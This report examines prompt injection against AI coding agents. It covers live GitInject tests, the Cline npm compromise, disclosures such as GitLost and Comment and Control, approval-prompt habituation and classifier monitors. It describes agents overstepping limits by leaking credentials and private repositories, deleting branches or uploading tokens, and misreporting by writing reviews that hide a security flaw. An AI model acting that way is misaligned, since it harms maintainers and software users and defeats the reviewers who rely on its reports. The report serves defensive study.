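| Get the reviewing agent to overlook a security flaw | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill for using the model | 4 | 4 |

At least one attack that the researchers rated highly severe succeeded against each provider. The Gemini results favor the attacker somewhat, because the researchers changed the event that starts the workflow to one that gives it access to the project's secrets even when an outsider opened the pull request. Google documents that option with a security warning. The researchers left the other providers' GitHub workflows as published.

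Running everything live was slow, but it made a large difference to the results. The researchers also ran 69 matched attack cases through three older benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Of these attacks, 14 succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo predicted only 4 of those successes, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none.

Those two still agreed with the live results in 55 of 69 cases (79.7%), compared with 51 (73.9%) for AgentDojo, because a test that always predicts failure is right whenever an attack fails. The benchmarks were not designed for this setting, and their simulated tools lacked a real machine's stored credentials and network limits.

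Live testing also exposed a false alarm. One attack worked all five times from the repository owner's account. But GitHub's rules kept the workflow from starting when the researchers repeated the attack from an outside account, so they dropped it from the results.

### The same request by two routes

To review a pull request, a workflow typically copies the project to a temporary machine with the proposed changes applied. If those changes include an agent instruction file, the harness loads it as usual, even though no maintainer has accepted it. An outsider can therefore write the instructions the agent follows when it reviews their pull request.

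In their central experiment, Isbarov and colleagues measured how much a request's location matters. They kept the model and the workflow fixed and placed the same request once in the pull request's description and once in an instruction file within the same unmerged pull request (one whose changes the maintainers have not yet accepted). They tested two requests, one to reveal a credential and one to leave a certain kind of security flaw out of the review.

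Seven of the nine models followed both requests when they came in the instruction file, which gives fourteen comparisons. In ten of them, the same request failed when it came in the description. The exceptions came from GPT-4o mini, which followed both requests either way, and from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, which overlooked the flaw either way.

The full results by model also include attacks through issues, which is why some models faced four attacks outside the instruction file:

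| Model | Successful attacks through descriptions and issues | Successful attacks through instruction files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
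| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The request to overlook a flaw is the more worrying of the two, because the agent doesn't have to do anything unusual. The pull request added a security module with a subtle mistake. Claude found the mistake when the planted instruction file was absent, but when the file was present, it wrote a review that raised only matters unrelated to security, and a maintainer reading that review would have had no sign that anything was missing.

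The model and the request were the same in each pair, so the difference must come from how the harness presents the text. Anthropic's workflow, for instance, explicitly tells the model to read and follow the project's instruction file. Training has evidently taught many models to refuse suspicious requests in a pull request's description, but that doesn't help when the harness has told the model to follow the text.

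Here the harness marks the text and also adds an instruction to obey it, which is probably a much stronger signal than the marking alone. That would explain the apparent conflict between this result and Ye and colleagues' finding that role markers had little effect on how models identify the source of a passage.

The effect didn't depend on exact wording. The researchers had a model write ten new versions of each request and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every version succeeded in the instruction file and failed in the description.

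They also tried two of the Claude Code attacks on workflows they had written for GitLab, another code-hosting site, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The attack using the instruction file worked in all five runs on each site. The one using the description failed on GitLab, as it had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face it revealed the credential in all five runs and hid the flaw in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from the operator's instructions, though they didn't examine it closely enough to be sure.

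Compliance also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both requests in every run, in the same harnesses where older models from the same companies complied. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Google model in the test, followed both, so newer models aren't necessarily resistant. The experiment doesn't show why the other two resisted.

Nor do five runs show that they are safe. For an attack that never succeeds in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval used in the paper is

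z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For n = 5 runs without a success, the upper limit is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. An attack with a true success rate of 43.4% would fail in all five runs about once in every 17 sets. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 73 runs without a success. By the same method, five successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate as low as 56.6%.

Five runs are still enough for the paired comparison because the two ranges don't overlap. The instruction file was more dangerous than the description for most of these models. The data are much weaker evidence of how often Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 would comply with an attacker who kept opening pull requests or tried a different request. The researchers reported their findings to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing, so some of the results may no longer hold.

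### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defenses against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave each defended agent five harmless review tasks to see what it could still do.

| Defense | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) | Harmless tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Leave no GitHub token in the project folder | 6 | 5 |
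| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent give advice but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 | 4 |
| All three, plus trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |

The token measure is the easiest to recommend. The step that copies a project to the temporary machine normally leaves a GitHub token there, and changing one line of the workflow prevents this without disrupting the harmless tasks. The researchers think every project should make the change, whether or not it uses an AI agent. However, it protects only that token, and one attack stole the key to the model provider's service instead.

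Restricting tools stopped the thefts, because they all relied on terminal commands, but it also blocked the one harmless task that needed a terminal. It did not stop the manipulated reviews, in which the attacker succeeds when the agent leaves something out.

Most instruction files are in Markdown, a plain-text format, and removing Markdown files stopped every attack that relied on one. But READMEs and other documentation are usually in Markdown too, so the agent can no longer review changes to them. Some harnesses also take instructions from other file types, and vendors keep adding more, so a list of dangerous files made today will probably be incomplete after the next update.

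All nine attacks in the test came from outsiders, so the perfect score for trusted authors is weak evidence for the defense. The defense wouldn't stop a malicious instruction file that the maintainers had already accepted. It also denies automatic reviews to newcomers, whose work probably needs the most checking.

In the table, attacks succeeded 9 out of 9 times against advice-only permission, partly because the researchers counted a misleading review as a success for the attacker even if the agent could no longer merge the change. The restriction is much more useful than that result suggests for a project where a person reads the code before merging it.

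The attack on the owner's bill uses a pull request that gives the model a great deal to read and write, and only the author filter stopped it. Each pull request cost the owner $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 even when it refused. A hundred would cost between $32 and $111, which is a nuisance for a company but could matter to a volunteer.

The table leaves out human approval. GitHub can hold an outsider's workflow until a maintainer approves it. Refusing approval stops every attack in the study, but it also stops the useful review, and once the maintainer approves the workflow, the agent is as exposed as before. Requiring approval still seems worthwhile for a small project, because a maintainer can quickly check the list of changed files to see whether an outsider has touched an instruction file.

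It is unclear how many projects strangers can attack in this way. A GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's Claude Code workflow component, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. But Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that, by default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's components run only when someone with permission to change the project triggers them. A maintainer has to turn that check off before a stranger can start the agent.

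Some maintainers have a reason to turn off the check that limits an agent to responding to insiders, because an agent that sorts bug reports is of little use with that limit. Anthropic's published example for sorting issues, which Isbarov and colleagues tested unmodified, has the check turned off.

### From a public issue to an unauthorized release

Cline's developers turned the check off in their own repository seventeen days after Daelman had called that setting "extremely dangerous". According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), they added a workflow on December 21, 2025, in which Claude read each new issue and helped sort it. Any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and the agent could run terminal commands.

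The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the code, which was public, and write on issues, but not change the code or publish anything. However, GitHub lets the workflows in a repository share a cache, a store of files they reuse to avoid repeating work. Cline's nightly release workflow used the same cache and held the credentials for publishing new versions. Someone who controlled the sorting workflow could tamper with files that the release workflow would later load and run.

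Each permission was fairly ordinary on its own, but together they connected a public form to Cline's users:

| Who or what | What it could do | What Cline changed |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user | Start the sorting agent by opening an issue | Removed the AI sorting workflows |
| The sorting agent | Run terminal commands on a temporary machine | Limited any future automation to reading, with no terminal |
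| The sorting workflow | Alter the shared cache | Stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials |
| The release workflow | Use long-lived publishing credentials | Replaced them, for the affected package, with proof of identity tied to each workflow run |

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on January 1, 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan published the report on February 9, and then removed the workflows within 30 minutes. It also began to replace its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The management page that Cline used to check the work showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

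On February 17, an unknown party used that token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. It was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which quotes a security company's blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer machines may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages and one machine can do so repeatedly.

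The altered version installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline found that its own program was identical to the previous release, and says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody received malicious code. However, the blog that LWN quotes describes OpenClaw as having full access to the system, and the attacker could just as easily have added malicious software. Cline also compared its other releases from the period with its source code and found no further tampering.

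The thief probably got in through a planted instruction, though this is not quite proven. The post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done with the sorting agent but includes no record of anyone doing it. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a series of test issues that a suspected attacker opened and closed in Cline's repository up to January 31. Khan apparently didn't open them, since a statement in the AI Incident Database says Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository.

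Cline removed the workflows so soon after Khan's public disclosure that anyone who attacked through them almost certainly did so before it. Answering the January report might have protected Cline, but a later disclosure would not have.

Cline concludes that giving a model a terminal while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access." This is a good rule for setting permissions even if the model refuses most attacks, because one successful attack was enough here. Replacing the npm token carefully would also have prevented the release, even long after the injection had worked.

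### Five disclosures from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have demonstrated related attacks on several other products, but this doesn't establish how often anyone has tried them on real projects.

In the earliest of the five, from May 2025, a person was using the assistant. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with one public repository and several private ones, whose assistant was connected to GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone could open an issue in the public repository, and one issue contained a planted instruction. When the user asked the assistant to look at the open issues, it followed the instruction, read the private repositories, and put what it found into a public pull request. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

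The assistant was Claude Desktop, which by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant notes that many people choose to allow everything and stop watching.

Invariant argued that GitHub could not fix this on its server alone, since the server had correctly returned what the user was entitled to read. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sells software that enforces such limits. Among other changes, GitHub (2025) began in August to scan the server's tool calls in public repositories and block any that contained a credential. That would not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because the salary it leaked wasn't a credential, and GitHub acknowledged that leaks of other data would get through.

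By December, GitHub (2025) had also started removing text that people reading the page can't see from what the server returns to a model. A planted instruction in visible text would still reach the model. An optional lockdown mode also withholds everything written by people who can't change the repository's code. This would have stopped the attack in Invariant's demonstration, but it would also have hidden every genuine bug report from an outsider.

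*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) reports a problem with the same basic structure in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing projects. Hidden instructions there could lead a coding agent to access sensitive data using the developer's permissions. As with GitHub's server, the agent's access depended on the developer it was working for, so a senior developer with access to many projects would be a better target than a newcomer.

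The other three disclosures concern agents in automated workflows. PromptPwnd, which the security company Aikido published in December 2025, included a test of the workflow that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI project, where anyone could open an issue. The agent had access to a key for Google's models, a Google Cloud token, and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Aikido used a private copy with test credentials and got the agent to publish those credentials. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido, which sells scanners for such mistakes, also found the same pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies.

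Daelman adds that with Claude Code's check turned off, an outsider could "almost always" get a privileged GitHub token. Isbarov and colleagues tried to steal a token through an issue and failed in every run with all three Claude models. These results are compatible because Daelman doesn't give the number of attempts, the models and the workflow may have improved in between, and one attack's failure doesn't rule out others succeeding.

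The Comment and Control attack illustrates the last point. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits it to the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Guan's post of April 15, 2026, included in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), describes how outsiders could use issues and pull requests to make all three agents leak the host repository's API keys and access tokens. Most models in the GitInject tests had refused requests that came this way.

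Copilot was the hardest of the three to attack. According to a press report on ThreatCluster, GitHub had added three protections outside the model: a filter on the settings the agent could read, a scan for secrets, and a firewall between the agent and the network. Guan reports bypassing all three. Google paid a $1,337 reward for the Gemini finding.

GitHub had also tried to build protection into Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets maintainers describe an automated job in ordinary language for an agent to carry out. In March 2026, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) presented isolation, limits on the agent's output, and thorough logging as the basis of the feature's security. Four months later, the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, a vulnerability that let a stranger obtain data from private repositories by posting one issue in a public one. The agent read a private repository and pasted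 its contents into a public comment, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Limits on output do little to prevent this, because posting comments is a large part of such an agent's job.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats the failure as a flaw in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's setup. GitHub can protect everyone from a product flaw with one change, but if the setup is at fault, every project has to check its own. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that no change to the code can fix the problem, and adds that GitHub had not yet documented it.

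For now, projects have to do much of the work of protecting themselves. A workflow that answers strangers in public rarely needs to read private repositories, and removing that access would have prevented this leak however the agent interpreted the issue. GitHub's documentation also recommends lockdown mode to protect against outsiders who open an issue to hijack a workflow. But Mira's colleagues set up their agent to label strangers' bug reports, and lockdown mode would hide almost all of those reports from it.

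## Why a developer's privileges raise the stakes

An agent that labels bug reports has to read text written by strangers, and that text may contain planted instructions. How much damage those instructions can do depends on the agent's privileges, meaning what it may read, change, run or send. On a laptop, a program normally has the privileges of the person who started it. Unless the developer sets up a sandbox or some other limit, the agent can open any file the developer can open and use any credential stored in the developer's account.

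### The compiler that overwrote the bills

This kind of problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a mishap from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also stored statistics on its own use in its home folder. The operating system let it write to that folder, which also held the company's billing records.

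One customer told the compiler to write its debugging notes to the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills with the notes.

Hardy found no faulty line in the compiler. Customers had good reasons to send their notes to other folders, and a list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive one. The code became unsafe when the company gave the compiler permission to write in its own home folder. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

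Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the notes file. Customers would have no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't direct the compiler to use it.

Mira's agent is in a similar position. A stranger can't log in to her cloud account, but her agent may be able to, and a few sentences in a bug report might direct it to do so. Hardy's remedy helps only partly. In the compiler, one piece of code wrote the statistics and another wrote the customer's notes, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. But a language model chooses every action from one mixed stream of text, so nobody can reliably tell whose wishes an action carries out.

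David C therefore advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He also recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who files a bug report can't publish a new version of Mira's program, so an agent that has read the report shouldn't be able to either.

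### What a developer's account reaches

Developers need more access than most office workers, because their job includes changing the systems that other people use. Their accounts commonly reach the following:

| What the account reaches | What a misled assistant could do | Who could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, including other projects on the computer | Copy private code or add a security flaw | The employer and the software's users |
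| Cloud credentials and SSH keys | Enter the company's servers | The employer and its customers |
| Credentials for a package registry | Publish an altered package | Everyone who installs it |
| Production data | Read, change or delete live records | The people in the records |
| The release process | Send out altered software under the maker's name | The software's users |

Few developers have all of these privileges. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 52% worked with confidential code, 49% with sensitive data, 38% with production systems, and 32% with systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Most respondents came from LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so these figures may not hold for developers in general.

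Agents have already misused this kind of access by accident. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, lists incidents at the company in which agents deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared repository, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. Nobody had planted an instruction; the agents were trying to help and went further than their users intended. An attacker who steers an agent with the same access can choose what it deletes, uploads or alters.

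The attacker may not need to know much about the victim's computer. Ordinary malware follows a fixed script and may fail on an unfamiliar machine. In their AIShellJack tests, Liu and colleagues found that assistants adjusted their approach when a first attempt worked badly.

A developer's privileges also extend to other people's computers, because users install what the developer publishes, as they did with the unauthorized version of Cline. The security company Sophos reports that Claude, during a test, uploaded a malicious package to the real public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and reached 15 systems outside the test, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages. The case shows how little time a maintainer has to withdraw a bad release, although it wasn't an injection attack.

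### The argument in four premises

The case that coding assistants are especially exposed rests on four premises:

1. To be useful, the assistant must read text that strangers can write.
2. It can't reliably tell that text from its user's orders.
3. It acts with the developer's privileges.
4. No dependable check comes between its choice of an action and the action itself.

If all four are true, a stranger who gets text to the assistant has some chance of using the developer's privileges. A company can avoid this risk by making any one of them false.

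The first premise can hold even for developers who work only on private code, because their agents may still read library documentation, web pages, and error reports containing customers' text. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) shows how much work it could take to exclude strangers entirely. In its example of an internal coding agent with access to production systems, software traces who wrote every piece of data and filters out untrusted authors, and people review anything the filter removes by mistake. A large company could perhaps do this.

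The second premise is becoming weaker as models improve. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Auto mode, where a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. But attacks outside that evaluation have worked, including the web-page attack by wunderwuzzi (Johann Rehberger). According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the reported success rates for his attack come from three versions, each run five times.

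Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. How much that 1% matters also depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. A 1% failure rate might be acceptable for an assistant that can only read one public project, but not for one that can publish software to thousands of users.

That premise is true only by default. Mira could run her agent in a sandbox with a credential that has very few permissions, so a successful attack would gain very little. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers said they restrict their agents' access.

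But restricting one tool may leave the agent another way to reach the same data. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor planted an instruction for Google's coding tool Antigravity in a web page that posed as a software guide. Antigravity's default settings blocked access to the file that held the user's cloud credentials, but the agent read it through the terminal instead, and the attack could send the credentials to an outsider. Willison reports that Google listed this kind of data theft as a known issue it was working to fix.

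### How often people approve

Approval prompts let a developer refuse a harmful action before it happens, but developers rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, compared with the 93% the company reported in March.

Most requests are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for a whole task, so they aren't agreeing to everything, although they turn down plans for many reasons besides safety.

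In an Anthropic experiment on dangerous commands, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing approval prompts with Auto mode. But low stakes don't easily explain why refusals fell during a session, because the stakes were the same throughout.

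A more likely explanation is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite earlier research that found this with security warnings. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to approve agents' requests. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired of the prompts.

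Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an agent's action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents working with users' files and finds that weak user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user let actions proceed automatically. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it allows everything in the script to run.

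People seem to do better when they have less to review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who had to decide on each action approved 40.3% of the ones that overreached. The tasks and actions differed from those in Anthropic's experiment, so the shorter session may not fully explain the better result. An attacker who got past the reviewer 40% of the time would still succeed often.

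Experience with security doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review:

| Group of developers | Often approve some type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all generated code | 61% |
| Other developers | 67% |
| Know of a security or privacy incident or concern involving agents | 70% |
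| Report no such knowledge | 43% |

The gap between the first two groups is small enough to be chance. The gap between the other two is larger and remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Learning about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Developers who rely heavily on agents in ways the survey didn't measure may both hear more about incidents and get more prompts.

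Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in each file, reported less careless approval of four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. This fits the finding about uninformative prompts, since a diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check. These findings are all self-reported, though, and people may not notice how little attention they pay.

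By Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about terminal commands.

### Replacing the tired reviewer

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and in the experiment with paid testers, Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The human testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so having them check its approvals would have added almost no protection.

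The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the files, web pages or tool responses the agent has read, so an instruction planted in them can't reach it directly. If Mira asks for a bug fix and her agent then tries to send her credentials to an unknown server, the classifier can detect that the action doesn't fit the request, whatever the bug report contained.

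Auto mode's classifier still misses dangerous actions. In Anthropic's March tests, it allowed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. With only 52 real actions, the true rate for that group could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic considered Auto mode a big improvement on having no prompts, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

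Willison accepts that Auto mode is better than constant prompts, but doubts that any version of it could catch a malicious package disguised as a normal part of running a project's tests. In that case, the action fits the request. When Rehberger reported the web-page attack, Anthropic replied that Auto mode was working as designed. According to Rehberger's paraphrase in The Next Web, the company called it a convenience feature and "not a security guarantee."

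The fourth premise is therefore weaker than it was when a developer's attention was the only check. Auto mode probably stops many attacks that a developer would approve out of habit, but its maker doesn't promise that it will stop every attack.

### Hasn't running strangers' code always been dangerous?

Attackers were tricking developers into running malicious code long before coding assistants existed. Datadog Security Labs' *Before The First Prompt* (2026) describes how attackers persuade developers to open hostile projects, for example as a job interview exercise. A developer who ran such a project by hand could lose the same credentials. For malware in test files and the configuration flaws described earlier, the assistant mostly adds another way to trigger an existing kind of attack.

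The comparison doesn't work for text that isn't code. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* explains that developers have traditionally protected themselves by looking at what a project contains before running it. Reading was safe, so if Mira had opened a false error report in her browser ten years ago, nothing would have happened unless she chose to follow its advice. When her agent reads the same report, it may carry out the advice before she has seen it.

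### What a click on "trust" covers

Another reply is that the developer has agreed to the risk. Many coding tools ask developers whether they trust an unfamiliar folder before starting an agent in it. The security company Adversa AI showed that a malicious project could start its own program on the developer's computer as soon as the developer said yes. Its TrustFall research covered Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line tool and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The attack led to a dispute about consent that is also relevant to prompt injection, although the attack itself doesn't involve a planted instruction.

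Anthropic declined to treat TrustFall as a vulnerability. In its view, a user who accepts "Yes, I trust this folder" has consented to everything the project contains. Adversa doesn't dispute that the trust decision is the boundary, but argues that the question doesn't give developers enough information to decide. It told SecurityWeek that whether users make an informed choice is "not a close question." VentureBeat reports that Anthropic gave similar answers to other researchers in 2026, classifying one report as out of scope and another as expected behavior.

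The wording of these questions supports Adversa's argument. According to Help Net Security, an older version of Claude Code warned explicitly that a project could run code and let the user trust the folder with that feature turned off. Anthropic later removed the warning and the option. Gemini CLI lists the programs that will start, so a careful reader can check them, while Copilot CLI doesn't mention them. All four tools select "yes" by default.

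Check Point Research found a similar problem in an earlier Claude Code dialog, which mentioned running files "with your permission." The researchers reasonably expected to be asked again before anything ran, but a program in the project started as soon as they accepted the dialog.

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that once a user has approved a folder, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI still treat it as trusted after its contents change. A developer might trust a project in January and download somebody else's changes in June without being asked to approve it again. The vendors confirmed that this behavior was intended.

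Trusting a folder is a poor basis for consent to prompt injection. An error report or a web page isn't in the folder, and an issue may not exist yet when the developer answers the trust dialog. A CI agent shows no dialog. Mira's answer also can't cover the people who install her program, because nobody asked them. Anthropic still has a point that a tool needs some boundary, since a developer who has decided to trust a project doesn't want to approve every file in it.

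### One instruction, four assistants

A developer's privileges don't make the model any easier to mislead. They increase the chance that the system permits a harmful action, and above all they increase the damage. The earlier chain of probabilities measures only how likely harm is, so it needs another factor:

expected damage = P(harm) × damage if harm occurs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a support assistant succeeds 5% of the time and each success causes $200 in damage. The expected damage is $10 per attempt. If an attack on a coding assistant is a fiftieth as likely to succeed, at 0.1%, but each success causes $500,000 in damage, the expected damage is $500 per attempt, which is 50 times higher.

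The same planted instruction can therefore be trivial in one product and disastrous in another. Consider an instruction to collect any credentials or private data available and send them to a stranger:

| Assistant | How it receives the text | What the attacker could gain | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | A user pastes in a document | A strange or misleading answer | The user, on reading the answer |
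| Support assistant | A customer sends a message | Other customers' details | Limits on its access to records |
| Coding assistant on a laptop | It reads a bug report, web page or project file | Private code and the developer's credentials | An approval prompt, classifier or sandbox |
| CI agent | A stranger opens an issue or pull request | Credentials in the workflow, perhaps including those for publishing | A classifier or limits that somebody set in advance |

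Liu and colleagues write that the harm from a chatbot stays in its text, where the user can reject it. That is mostly right, though a user can still believe a misleading answer. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD turned off its customer service bot after customers got it to swear. The customers typed the instructions themselves, so this was direct injection, but it shows how minor the damage can be when a bot has little access.

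A hijacked support assistant can do more harm because it reads other people's records. In September 2025, Willison described an attack that Noma had demonstrated on Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent for sales and support. Noma planted an instruction in a public form for potential customers. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, it leaked data about other potential customers. Salesforce responded by restricting which outside addresses the agent's answers could link to. The leak was serious, but it exposed data from only one system, whereas the cloud credentials in the Antigravity demonstration could give access to several.

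The CI agent isn't always the most dangerous of the four. It usually runs on a temporary machine without the developer's personal files, and if its only credential can add labels to issues, an attack can do much less damage there than on Mira's laptop. If the agent has a publishing credential, the damage can be far worse, because one attack may reach every user of the software.

### Are all three parts of the lethal trifecta needed?

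*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the danger of combining access to private data, exposure to text written by strangers, and a way to send data out. The Supabase demonstration had all three. Willison warns that vendors can't protect users who create this combination themselves by mixing tools.

An attacker needs all three to steal data. The private data is the target, the strangers' text carries the planted instruction, and the way out lets the data leave. But it is difficult to list every way a coding agent could send data out. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can carry stolen data, and so can a link that the user clicks.

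Other kinds of harm don't need all three parts:

| Harm | Needs private data? | Needs a way to send data out? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a cloud credential | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Deleting a project's files | No | No | Permission to delete |
| Publishing an altered release | No | No | Permission to publish |
| Getting a review to omit a security flaw | No | No | A maintainer who relies on the review |

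The only thing all four cases share is that the agent reads strangers' text, without which the attacker could not influence it. The GitInject experiments demonstrated the last case, which needs the least access.

The Cline incident involved more than one of these harms. The attacker stole a publishing credential, and the people who downloaded the altered program were harmed by what it installed, without the attacker needing to take any data from them. AgentWiki, an online reference work, presents the incident as a case of the trifecta, with the workflow's secrets as the private data. That describes the first harm well but not the second.

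In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed Meta's broader version. Meta's rule allows an agent no more than two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a database. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval.

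Under Meta's rule, some harmful combinations still count as safe. Willison soon added a correction, noting that an agent may do harm even without access to anything private if it reads strangers' text and can change things. For example, it can delete a public project's documentation or fill its issue tracker with spam.

The rule also relies on supervision when the agent has the most power. Meta lists users blindly confirming warnings as one way a design that follows the rule can fail, and the fact that the testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands suggests this would happen often. If an agent has all three properties, removing one is safer than adding another confirmation prompt.

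## How often such attacks occur outside the laboratory

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations, in which researchers planted the text themselves to find out what an agent would do. Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often anyone tries it. Counts of real cases are easy to misread, because people use "prompt injection" for several different things:

| What a study might count | What it would mean for Mira |
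|---|---|
| Planted text | An issue in her project contains instructions for AI agents, possibly harmless ones |
| An attempted attack | An outsider wrote the instructions to turn her agent against her |
| A successful attack | Her agent carried them out, and the outsider got what they wanted |
| A demonstration | Researchers did the same thing to show that it was possible |

Most planted text isn't an attack, and many attacks fail, so finding a lot of it doesn't mean there are many victims. Demonstrations and real incidents can also overlap. Tenet's false error reports were a demonstration, but the agents that ran its code apparently belonged to real companies.

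### 43 attacks in 142.7 million items

Nakibly and Babo made the first large count of this kind on GitHub. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added about 47.6 million more items, including comments, from a public archive of GitHub activity. These items went back to August 2025. They then used software to find text that GitHub doesn't display to people but that an agent receives, and 4.9 million items contained some.

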